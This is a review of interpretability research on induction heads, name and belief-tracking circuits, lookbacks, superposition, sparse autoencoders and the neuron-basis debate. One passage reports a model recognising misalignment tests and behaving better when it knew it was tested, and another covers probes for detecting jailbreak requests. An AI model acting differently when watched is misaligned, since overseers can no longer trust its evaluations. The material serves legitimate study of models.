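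In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) came closer to deriving the procedure from the training rule, though only for a toy task. Their model reads a list of labeled items and then has to give the label of one of them. It has two attention layers and no MLP layers. They proved that if all weights start at zero and the data has certain symmetries, training can move the weights in only 19 directions, however large the model is.

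The proof doesn't show which of the 19 the model will use. In experiments, three grew large, and together they form an induction head. One makes each label attend to the item before it, another makes the final item attend to the label that now carries a matching item, and the third outputs that label. When Muşat and colleagues allowed only these three to change, the head emerged in almost the same way and slightly sooner. They then proved that the three always emerge in the same order.

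In this toy task, the training time before the head emerges grows with the square of the context length, whereas under the law for natural text, the head emerges after fewer updates when contexts are longer. The results probably differ because the toy model receives a training signal only from the final answer, so a longer list adds more wrong labels to choose from but no further signal. Aoyama and colleagues give a similar explanation for a conflict between their results and another study's. In natural text, a longer context also makes retrieval harder, but it adds more tokens and more repeated pairs to each update, and those effects were larger in their experiments.

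## Keeping track of who goes with what

Given "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie. Who loves pie?", a language model should answer "Ann". The words "Ann" and "pie" each have the same embedding in every prompt, so the model has to link the two while processing this one. Researchers call this entity binding. Induction heads can't do it alone, because "Ann" never comes after "pie" in the text. The vector at "Ann" also can't contain anything about pie, which comes later.

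### Choosing between two names

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, traced a simpler case in GPT-2 small, which has 12 layers of 12 attention heads. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 sentences of this kind, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name 99.3% of the time, and the average difference over all the sentences was 3.56.

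A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, discard any that has occurred twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers identified 26 heads, in seven groups, that carry out this procedure.

| Heads | Where they act | What they do |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate-token | second "John" | attend to the first "John" and record its position |
| Previous-token | word after the first "John" | copy information about "John" to this position |
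| Induction | second "John" | attend to the word after the first "John" and record the same position |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | final "to" | attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name-mover | final "to" | attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover | final "to" | attend to names and lower their scores |
| Backup name-mover | final "to" | raise the score of "Mary" if the regular name movers are missing |

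Wang and colleagues found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Unlike ordinary patching, it changes only what a head passes to chosen later components, which separates the head's direct effect from its effects through other heads. They took the replacement activations from sentences with three unrelated names. When they patched what the S-inhibition heads pass to the name movers' queries, the name movers attended more to the first "John" and less to "Mary".

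The S-inhibition heads receive the repeated name's identity and position from the duplicate-token and induction heads and pass both on, but position has the larger effect. Replacing the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads with output from a sentence where the repeated name was in a different position did at least 88% as much damage as patching the S-inhibition heads. Using output from a sentence with a different name in the same position did less than 8% as much. So the duplicate-token and induction heads mostly pass on the repeated name's position, although researchers first described induction heads as copying heads.

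Wang and colleagues then tested the whole circuit and found that it kept 87% of the model's logit difference when they held everything outside it at average values. They also removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. Both got worse by the same amount when the researchers chose the heads at random or by group. But a deliberate search for bad cases found sets of heads whose removal left a gap of up to 3.09 logits between the two, so the circuit is missing something the model can use.

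The circuit also repairs itself. Removing all the regular name movers reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because the backup heads took over. Wang and colleagues suspected that dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of the network, had made the model robust to missing parts.

Wang and colleagues also used the circuit to predict failures. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause more errors. Inserting "Mary had a good day" before the last sentence raised the share of wrong choices from 0.7% to 23.4%, while the share was 0.4% with a similar sentence about John. They conceded that someone could have thought of these examples without the circuit.

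### One task, several circuits

The 2022 circuit is an average over many sentences. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Rohr and colleagues, 2026) traces a separate circuit for each prompt. When a head attends to a token, the method splits the match between query and key into pairs of directions and finds which earlier components wrote along them. It then removes the largest contributions until the head stops attending to that token. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention.

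In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters by the order of the names. In Pythia-160M, they clustered by surface wording, such as whether the sentence began with "While" or "Then". Many of GPT-2's heads received similar signals in both clusters, but one of the main name movers, head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9), received very different ones. When the indirect object is the second name, as in "Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave…", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal that Franco and colleagues describe as "second item in a parallel pair", and head 9.9 detects that signal. When the indirect object comes first, head 9.9 can't use this signal and relies on more general cues about repeated structure.

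A language model wrote these descriptions, and Franco and colleagues call them suggestive. In GPT-2 small, 63% of the signals had a description that fitted the signal's strongest examples better than it fitted random text, but in the larger Gemma-2 2B only 31% did. The clusters don't depend on the descriptions, and they also appeared in a multilingual model. That model used many of the same heads for prompts in English, Spanish, French and Portuguese, though the signals were partly language-specific.

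In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) questioned whether the task has a single circuit. They treated GPT-2 small as a graph with about 32,500 connections between components and searched for a small set of connections that could choose the right name when all the others were set to zero. They repeated the search with a penalty for reusing connections. The two sub-networks had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each chose the right name every time. The sub-networks shared 96 connections, 4.1% of the connections found in either one.

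Even three connections were enough for 86.7% accuracy. They run from the input to the first MLP layer, from there to the values of head 10.7, and from that head to the output. Head 10.7 is a negative name mover in the 2022 circuit, which might explain why this works. With nothing feeding its queries or keys, the head would spread its attention evenly and lower the score for "John" more than for "Mary", because "John" appears twice.

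Backup heads take over after damage, whereas Chen and colleagues argue that their alternative sub-networks are all active during normal use. It is less clear that the intact model relies on each of them. With the first sub-network removed, GPT-2 still had about 93% of the second one's connections, but it chose the right name only 46% of the time, which is no better than guessing. The second sub-network evidently works when the rest of the model is switched off, but not when only the first sub-network is removed.

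The overlap also depends on what the circuits have to reproduce. With another search method, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6% of their connections when they only had to choose the right name, and 34% when they had to match GPT-2's probabilities for every token. The 2022 circuit is therefore good evidence about what certain heads do in certain sentences, but it isn't the only set of parts that can produce the answer.

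### How a lookback works

In the indirect-object task, the model can eliminate one name because it is repeated, but it can't answer "Who loves pie?" that way. According to *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026), Feng and Steinhardt (2023) were the first to suggest that models give things that belong together the same label and use the label to find one from the other. In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Prakash, Shapira and colleagues worked out how such labels can lead to an answer.

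In one of their stories, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, and neither character sees what the other does. Suppose the question is what Carla believes the cup contains. Llama-3-70B-Instruct, a model from Meta, appears to find the answer in five steps:

1. It gives each character, container and drink an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. Carla is the second character, the cup is the second container and coffee is the second drink.
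2. Attention heads copy the IDs of Carla and the cup to the position of "coffee", where they act as an address. Next to the address is a payload, the ordering ID of the coffee.
3. When the question mentions Carla and the cup, heads copy the same two IDs to the last position of the prompt, where they act as a pointer.
4. A later head turns the pointer into a query and the addresses into keys. "Second character, second container" matches the address at "coffee", so the head retrieves the payload, "second drink".
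5. "Second drink" now acts as a pointer itself. It matches the same ID at the position of "coffee", and this time the payload is the word "coffee".

Prakash and colleagues call this pattern a lookback. The model processes the story before the question, so it can't select the relevant facts in advance. Leaving labelled information in place lets it retrieve those facts once it reaches the question.

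The strongest evidence comes from a patching test on 80 pairs of stories. In the first story, Carla's coffee is the second drink. In the second, Carla and the cup come first, the drinks are new, and the correct answer is the first drink, say "tea". The researchers copied the residual stream at the last position from the run on the second story into the run on the first, one layer at a time.

When they patched a layer after 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases, so the vector already contained the answer. When they patched a layer between 34 and 52, the model consistently answered "beer", which was not the answer in either original run. The vector at those layers must have carried something like "the first drink", which is beer in the first story. If it had carried the word "tea", the model would have answered "tea", and if it had identified Carla and the cup by name, the answer would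 have stayed "coffee". General damage from the patch is unlikely to explain the result, since the model gave the specific answer that the hypothesis predicted. The second lookback, which fetches the word, therefore takes place between layers 52 and 56.

In another test, Prakash and colleagues relied on the address and the pointer having the same source. They swapped the ordering IDs at the character and container words. When the swap changed both the address and the pointer, the two still matched and the answer usually stayed the same. When they held the drink positions fixed, so that only the pointer changed, the model named the other drink. This worked in layers 20 to 34.

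### Beliefs, photographs and copied variables

These stories resemble the Sally-Anne test from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look. The correct answer is the basket, because Sally still believes the marble is there. In the stories about drinks, characters know only what they did or saw, so the model can answer by finding the character, container and drink that belong together.

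If the text adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the model needs a further step. Prakash and colleagues found evidence of a third lookback, in which the model gives the sentence about who can see whom its own label. Up to layer 23, patching that sentence alone could change whether the model treated one character as aware of the other's actions. After layer 31, patching the question alone was enough. Between those layers, the researchers had to patch both, as expected if an address in one place had to match a pointer in the other. This lookback may retrieve the ordering ID of the observed character, but that is less certain.

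*Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task Using Domain-General Mechanisms* (Sahin, Webb and Frankland, 2026) tested whether such answers depend on anything specific to minds. It compared stories about outdated beliefs with stories about outdated photographs, which show an object where it used to be. It also used Python code. After `b = a.copy()`, `b` keeps its old value when the program changes an element of `a`, whereas after `b = a`, `b` changes too.

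In Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, largely the same attention heads, most of them in layers 29 to 35, detected when a belief, photograph or code variable no longer matched the current state. The heads' effects in the belief task correlated at 0.90 with their effects in the code task and at 0.76 with those in the photograph task. A mostly separate group of heads in later layers retrieved the answer.

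The researchers then steered 22 of the heads with directions computed from each task. On belief questions, the direction from the photograph task moved the answer by 23.2 logits, slightly more than the belief task's own direction, which moved it by 20.9. The direction from the code task moved it by 15.6. The belief and photograph directions transferred less well to code, where they had 36% and 39% of the effect of code's own direction.

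Sahin and colleagues also removed the difference between false and true beliefs from the residual stream just before the retrieval heads. Those heads then attended more to the object's current location than to its old one, so this difference seems to work as a pointer, as in a lookback. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) describes a similar division between a place that holds the value and a router that selects the belief or the reality. Its interventions did not test queries and keys directly, so it is unclear whether the router is the lookback pointer.

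A model can therefore answer simple belief questions systematically, using mechanisms that also handle photographs and variables. This doesn't rule out additional processing specific to beliefs, and it is much weaker evidence that the model understands other minds in general.

### Position, word and pointer

An ordering ID locates something by its place in a list. In a list of only two or three items, every item is near an end. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and found two other ways models retrieve the right word.

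- The positional mechanism keeps the place of the relevant group, such as "the second clause".
- The lexical mechanism keeps the word in the question, such as "Ann", and finds the group that contains it.
- The reflexive mechanism keeps a pointer to the answer word itself.

They designed pairs of prompts so that each mechanism would lead to a different answer after a single patch.

| Clause | First prompt | Second prompt |
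|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann loves ale | Joe loves ale |
| 2 | Joe loves jam | Ann loves pie |
| 3 | Pete loves pie | Pete loves jam |
| 4 | Tim loves tea | Tim loves tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Answer | tea | pie |

The researchers copied the vector at the last position of the second prompt into the first prompt, at the last layer before the model retrieves the answer. If the vector carries "second clause", the model should now answer "jam", because the second clause of the first prompt is about Joe and jam. If it carries "Ann", the answer should be "ale". If it carries a pointer to "pie", the model should find that word in the third clause and answer "pie". An answer of "tea" would mean the patch had no effect.

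A model needs the reflexive mechanism to answer questions like "Who loves pie?" In the statement, "Ann" comes before "pie", so information about "pie" can't reach the position of "Ann", and a lexical search has nothing to match there. The model can instead copy a pointer to "Ann" forwards, first to "pie" in the statement, then to "pie" in the question, and finally to the last position.

In the example above, an answer of "pie" could also mean that the vector already contained the answer. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore made the answer to the second prompt a word that was missing from the first, such as "cod". Patching at the same layer did not make the model output "cod", since the pointer had nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did, because by then the model had retrieved the word.

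Blocking attention gave further evidence. When the answer came first in its group, accuracy fell to 6% after the researchers stopped the word in the question from attending to its earlier occurrence and the token after it. When the answer came later, accuracy stayed at 90% even when the question word could not attend to any of the listed words, because a lexical search needs only the question word itself.

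The study tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on two of the tasks, and two of those models on all ten. The results were consistent. With 20 groups, position dominated for the first and last groups but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle. Many of the remaining answers came from groups close to the right position, so the model's information about position seemed to be approximate. The lexical and reflexive mechanisms were more precise. The lexical one mattered most when the answer was the last word in its group, and the reflexive one when it was the first.

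Gur-Arieh and colleagues combined the three in a formula. If the mechanisms point to groups p, l and r, the score of the word in group i is

score(i) = w_pos × N(i; p, σ(p)²) + w_lex(l) × [i = l] + w_ref(r) × [i = r]

N is a bell curve centred on p. Its width σ depends on p, so position can be less precise in the middle of the list. The square brackets equal 1 when the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. The researchers fitted the weights and the width to the results of patching experiments, then tested the formula on held-out combinations of p, l and r.

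For Gemma-2 2B on a task about musicians, the formula's probabilities had an average similarity of 0.95 to the model's, where 1 means identical. The study reports this as 95% agreement, but it doesn't measure how often the formula or the model gives the right answer. A formula that used only an exact position scored 0.44, which is worse than the 0.50 for giving every group the same probability.

### Why long prompts cause errors

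Language models often use information from the middle of a long prompt less reliably than information from its beginning or end. Imprecise information about position could help explain this. When looking up the tenth item in a list, a model might return the ninth or eleventh if the word-based mechanisms don't correct the error.

The number of groups in a list seems to matter more than the length of the text alone. When Gur-Arieh and colleagues padded shorter lists with neutral sentences to match the length of a list of 20 groups, the balance between mechanisms still depended mainly on the number of groups. But with 10,000 tokens of filler, the lexical mechanism weakened, and positional information almost disappeared for the first half of the list, except for the first group. The researchers suggest this may explain errors in the middle of long prompts, but they did not show that it causes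 those errors in ordinary documents.

*One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) reports a related loss in Qwen and Pythia models. Its probes could read a target's colours from the model's activations only slightly better than a distractor's, and this advantage disappeared within about 16 filler sentences. But information that fades at one position may still be available at its source, where the model can retrieve it with a lookback.

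A model's architecture also affects how it retrieves information. Many models use rotary position embedding, or RoPE, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on their position. Some newer hybrid designs vary RoPE between layers or omit it from the layers that can attend to the whole prompt. Enouen and Galhotra (2026), in *Shifting Mechanisms*, applied the three-way patching test to 22 models. Position was the most common mechanism in all 13 models that used RoPE uniformly, and in none of the nine hybrids. Position's share of the answers that followed one of the three mechanisms ranged from 65% in Qwen2.5-72B to 22% in the smallest Gemma-4 model.

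These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also examined models with 665 million parameters that shared the same training settings. Restricting some layers to nearby tokens did not reduce reliance on position, but also removing RoPE from the layers that see the whole prompt cut the ratio of positional to word-based answers from 0.30 to 0.14. This change made models better at answering questions about long texts and finding several targets in them, but worse at telling similar keys apart. Models can confuse similar items when they search by content and neighbouring items when they search by position.

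### Beyond templates and correct answers

Most of these experiments used sentences built from templates. Prakash and colleagues filled four templates from lists of 103 characters, 21 containers and 23 drinks. Templates allow clean swaps, but they also make position an unusually reliable guide to what goes with what. Gur-Arieh and colleagues found the same pattern when they randomly varied the phrasing of each group, though every prompt was still a list of similar facts.

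Real texts often relate the same people and things in several ways. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) extends the analysis to facts spread over several sentences. It describes a grid in activation space, with one coordinate for the entity and another for the relation, so that a table's country of manufacture has its own cell. *Slot Machines* (2026) found that one token position can hold information about both the current entity and the previous one, but that the tested models could use the information about the previous entity only in limited ways.

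The choice of test cases also limits the conclusions. Prakash and colleagues ran their patching tests only on examples that the model answered correctly, and Franco and colleagues traced only correct completions. This is sensible for studying how a model succeeds, but it reveals little about the model's failures. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), GPT-2 small got 79.7% of indirect-object prompts right, so analyzing only correct answers would have left out about a fifth of the prompts.

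Models often fail once belief stories become less regular. Sahin and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which a program searched for difficult stories about characters who enter, leave, talk and move objects. GPT-4o answered 9% of the questions correctly, and Llama-3.1-70B answered none correctly. Those models are now old, but Llama-3.1-70B is close in size and design to the model in which Prakash and colleagues found the lookback. That model had scored above 90% on the researchers' own stories.

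Prakash and colleagues tried two harder settings. On BigToM, an existing set of more varied stories, they found signs of the same steps at similar layers, but the information occupied different directions in the residual stream. They also wrote stories with three characters, three containers and three drinks. All three models they studied could answer when no character saw another act, and patching experiments on Qwen2.5-14B showed the same two lookbacks. When the stories also stated who could see whom, none of the models answered consistently, so the researchers did not trace the mechanism for those stories.

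## Whether single neurons or combinations of them stand for concepts

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network from 2014, responded strongly to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah, Nick Cammarata and colleagues described it in *Zoom In* (2020), and it became the best-known example of a polysemantic neuron, one that seems to respond to several unrelated things.

According to *Curve Detectors*, an article from the same research programme, researchers might be able to reverse-engineer a whole network if every neuron were meaningful and the connections between neurons formed meaningful circuits. A neuron that responds to both cats and cars was a problem for this plan, since it suggested that networks represent concepts in some unit other than the neuron. The patching experiments on names and lookbacks don't show what that unit is, because most of them moved a whole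 residual stream vector or a whole head's output, and either can contain many concepts at once.

### More concepts than dimensions

For several years, the leading explanation was superposition. Under this hypothesis, a network with fewer neurons than concepts represents each concept as its own direction, spread over many neurons, and the directions overlap.

Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three concepts. With one neuron per concept, the third has no place. But the layer can use three directions at 120 degrees to one another:

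cat = (1, 0), car = (−0.5, 0.87), tree = (−0.5, −0.87)

The next layer can measure each concept by taking the dot product of the activations with that concept's direction. If a picture shows only a car, the activations are (−0.5, 0.87), and the readings are 1 for "car" and −0.5 for the other two. Setting negative values to zero leaves only the reading for "car". If the picture shows a cat and a car, the activations add up to (0.5, 0.87), and the readings for both fall to 0.5. The scheme therefore works well if the concepts seldom occur together. The first neuron looks polysemantic because its activation changes with all three concepts, even though each direction has only one meaning.

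Overlap causes much less error in larger spaces. The dot product of two random unit vectors in d dimensions typically has a size of about 1/√d, which is 0.016 when d is 4,000, and the number of directions that can be nearly perpendicular to one another grows exponentially with d. The small overlaps still add up. With k concepts active at full strength, the error in reading another one is roughly √(k/d), so 40 active concepts in 4,000 dimensions give an error of about 0.1.

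*Toy Models of Superposition*, by Elhage and colleagues (2022), showed that small networks learn such arrangements when their inputs are sparse enough. Early results from language models also fit the idea. In *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023), Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a one-layer model on a 14-point scale of interpretability. The median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

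### How a sparse autoencoder finds features

If concepts are directions, researchers have to find the directions. A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, is a second network that they train for this purpose on activations saved from the model. It computes

f = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

where x is a vector of activations and f is a much longer list of feature strengths. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, which we can take to have length 1, and x̂ is the SAE's attempt to rebuild x from the features. The loss is

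‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises a poor reconstruction, the second penalises the use of many features, and λ sets the balance.

The three directions above show what the second term does. They add up to zero, so the activations (1, 0) equal "cat", but they also equal twice "cat" plus "car" plus "tree". Both descriptions reconstruct the vector perfectly, but the penalty is λ for the first and 4λ for the second, so training favours the description with one concept. The penalty also makes the SAE slightly underestimate a concept's strength. If the true strength is 1, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is lowest at f = 1 − λ/2.

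Nobody specifies what the features should mean, so researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most strongly and describe what they have in common, or ask a language model to do it. In the one-layer model, the median feature scored 12 on the scale where the median neuron had scored 0. Barez and colleagues trace the method to decades of earlier work on sparse coding, but this result made it the main tool for studying language models.

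### The Golden Gate Bridge feature

In May 2024, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the method to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet, in *Scaling Monosemanticity*. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, the largest with about 34 million features. In all three, an average of fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstruction accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations.

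One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. The researchers identified it from the passages that activated it, then had another Claude model rate how well passages at different activation strengths matched that description. Nearly all the passages that activated it most strongly referred to the bridge, while weaker activations came from passages that included mentions of other tourist attractions and similar bridges. The feature also responded to mentions of the bridge in Japanese, Russian and several other languages, and to photographs of it, although the SAE's training data contained no images.

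Templeton and colleagues then fixed the feature at ten times its highest normal value and asked the model about its physical form. The model replied that it was the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the altered model for a day, and it mentioned the bridge when answering unrelated questions.

The feature varied with something in the text, and changing it changed the answers to match, so it carries content in the sense used above for internal states. But the steering set the feature to ten times its normal maximum, a level the model never reaches by itself, so it is weak evidence about the feature's role in ordinary answers. The feature was also a vivid example from a list of 34 million, so it may not be typical.

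### Features that split, absorb one another or change between runs

The features researchers find depend on how many they ask for. A single San Francisco feature in Anthropic's smallest SAE became two features in the middle one and eleven in the largest. Because of this feature splitting, no list size is obviously right. Even the largest list was incomplete. Claude 3 Sonnet could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them.

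Feature absorption follows from the loss. Suppose "animal" and "dog" are directions at right angles, and every text about a dog contains both at strength 1. Two separate features add 2λ to the loss. One feature that points diagonally between them needs a strength of √2, so it adds only 1.41λ. The SAE therefore tends to build the animal part into its "dog" feature, and the "animal" feature then activates on cats and horses but not on dogs. Anyone who used it to detect animals would find unexplained gaps. Chanin and colleagues documented this in 2024 with spelling. A feature for words that begin with S failed to activate on "short", which had its own feature.

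The features an SAE learns also depend on its random starting weights. In 2025, Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs with 131,000 features on the same activations from Llama 3 8B, changing only those weights, and found that only about 30% of the features were shared. The SAEs had met the same training objective in different ways, like the sorting networks that reached the same loss with different procedures. This makes it hard to argue that any one of them has recovered the model's own concepts.

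An SAE can also reconstruct activations well without recovering the features that produced them. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) tested four types of SAE on artificial activations built from known features. Three of them explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the true features. What an SAE leaves out may matter a great deal to the model. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that replacing one layer's activations with an SAE's reconstruction typically made a model predict only as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. This was often hard to see in published figures, because a small rise in loss can correspond to a large difference in training.

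### Google DeepMind's tests and change of direction

An imperfect list of features might still be useful. In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported testing SAEs on a task that matters in its own right, detecting harmful requests. They trained classifiers on activations from a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model, using 4,046 examples, and tested the classifiers on 3,850 examples from other datasets, with jailbreaks (wordings meant to get around a model's refusals) not seen in training. Some prompts contained harmful text but asked for something innocent, such as repeating it in capitals.

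They expected SAE features to do well on the new jailbreaks, because a classifier built from a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to rely on accidental patterns in the training data. But a linear probe on the residual stream was nearly perfect, even on the new jailbreaks. A classifier that used a single SAE feature couldn't fit the training examples, and one that used about 20 could, but did distinctly worse than the probe on the new jailbreaks. Further SAE training on chat data closed about half of the gap. A linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction also did worse than one on the original vector, so the SAE had probably discarded relevant information.

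Smith and colleagues also suggested that the model may have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case the SAE could be working properly while the probe combines many concepts. Either way, the probe is better for detecting harmful requests, and it takes much less compute. The SAE did help the team notice that harmful and harmless prompts in their data differed in formatting, such as brackets at the end. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) reported similar results from simpler methods for finding such flaws. It also found that adding SAE probes to a set of standard ones brought no consistent improvement.

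The DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority after these results. In December 2025, it announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to working on specific safety problems, each with a measurable task. It now recommended trying the simplest methods first.

One reason was that the team had spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity, but felt it had learned little about whether SAEs described a model in terms people could understand. Reconstruction errors showed no sign of going away, and self-repair made ablations hard to interpret. The other reason was that models now showed behaviour worth studying directly, such as recognising that they were being tested, and existing methods worked poorly on long chains of reasoning and tool use.

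The team's main example came from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had scored 0% on tests for misaligned behaviour, but it was recognising the tests and choosing the most ethical action. When Anthropic researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAE features did no better. This is good evidence that a partial understanding can be useful, but it doesn't show that a fuller one is impossible, and Google DeepMind explicitly left that question open. The team also kept using SAEs to find things nobody had thought to look for, such as internal signs of whether a model has information about a person.

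### The 2026 challenge to superposition

In October 2026, Cammarata, one of the researchers who had found the cat-and-car neuron, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread it. Cammarata wrote that networks had never packed unrelated concepts together to save space, or at least that the famous examples didn't show it. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which draws on a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata argued that the neuron responded to a V shape common to cats and cars.

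The original evidence for superposition also included a circuit in which a car detector seemed to spread into a set of dog neurons. Cammarata and Olah had interpreted this as the network storing "car" in a combination of neurons from which later layers could retrieve it. Cammarata then reexamined the circuit and found nothing in the later layers that retrieved "car" from the combination, and knew of no other published circuit with the same structure.

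Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with more recent architectural improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. In the new network's last layer, 99 to 100% of the neurons were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original's. Under superposition, a smaller network should mix more unrelated things in each neuron. But when versions that differed in size by a factor of 300 were compared, neurons in the small ones stood for broader concepts instead. For example, a single neuron in a small network covered many kinds of car, while a larger network had a neuron for each kind. That is probably the strongest part of the case, although it concerns image models.

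Cammarata proposes recursive generalization as the explanation for most of the polysemantic neurons that remain. In this account, a neuron starts by detecting one pattern and adds others during training, each related to the one before. One neuron in a language model first detected the letters "iy", later "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". In the finished model, "iy" and "do it yourself" look unrelated, but saved checkpoints show that "diy" connects them. Under superposition, by contrast, the patterns a neuron detects can be unrelated, as long as they rarely interfere with each other.

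A V shape found afterwards is weak evidence, because a determined reader can find a link between almost any two things. Researchers get much better evidence by watching an offshoot as it grows.

In current models, a neuron's activation can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and the two signs, called poles, can mean different things. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% remain unexplained. In a 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI, GPT-4 wrote and tested explanations of an older model's neurons, and about 1.7% of the neurons counted as interpretable by the most generous measure.

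These figures don't measure the same thing, because the model, tools, unit and standard all changed between them. Cammarata says the 90% depends on how one counts weak activations and what qualifies as a single concept. A neuron for the *Titanic*, for example, also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

### Testing neurons in a language model

In November, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) reported more systematic experiments in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. Cammarata is a co-author, and the whole team works at Goodfire, an interpretability company. They studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which each layer has many small MLP blocks called experts and a router sends each token to a few of them.

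Tigges and colleagues first tested how many neurons the model needs at a time. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts and set the other 92.2% to zero. This raised the loss by 2.9%. They call the rise modest, but Bushnaq's warning about small rises in loss applies here too.

To learn what each neuron does when it is strongly active, they then traced which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, and grouped these small circuits into "modes". Most neurons had one mode, or one that mattered far more than the rest. One neuron, for example, has a main mode for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. Grouping by circuit puts two texts in the same mode if the network handles them the same way, even when they don't look alike. It also avoids some of the arguments about what counts as a single concept.

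Finally, AI agents ran experiments on neurons and wrote a short description of each, which a judge model used in three tests:

- It predicted whether a neuron would fire in a passage with 95% accuracy, when the alternative was random text.
- It simulated a neuron's activation token by token where the neuron fires strongly. Putting the simulated values in place of an ablated neuron recovered 73% of the damage that could be recovered.
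- It wrote text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The 95% is less impressive than it sounds, since even a vague description of a Colorado neuron would separate Colorado from random text. A harder comparison would use similar text, such as passages about Wyoming. The simulation is a stricter test, because it uses the description to predict how strongly a neuron fires on each word, and those predictions have to work inside the model. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are polysemantic, and their results are best where activations are strong.

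inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss. Larger models in the same family needed a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons went up in every family of ordinary models, those without experts.

| Family | Sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
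|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

Goodfire's reported figure of 7.8% is low partly because Tigges and colleagues did not prune the model's shared expert, which processes every token. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, the model needed 12% of them. In two other mixture-of-experts models, much of the neurons' apparent selectivity came from the router, which had already sorted the tokens into groups of similar tokens. This may not hold for the model Goodfire used, where the choice of expert depends less on the token. The neurons may still have meaning, but there are a great many of them to take into account.

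Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, support Goodfire's view with a different approach. They interpreted the fixed vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream, using the Jacobian lens, a method for finding the words that an internal state makes a model ready to say. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the Gospel writer John. It adds "John" both times, although the inputs that activate it make it look polysemantic. In the cases they sampled, neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

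In *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) still expects something like superposition in the residual stream, which has to carry information from every layer in a limited number of dimensions. MLP layers have less need to compress information, and if they did so as well, the overlaps would add too much noise. A method that divides a model's weights into separately active parts also found fewer parts than neurons in the MLP layers. On this view, SAEs trained on the residual stream address a real problem, even if they aren't needed for MLP neurons.

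### Describing neurons and explaining a computation

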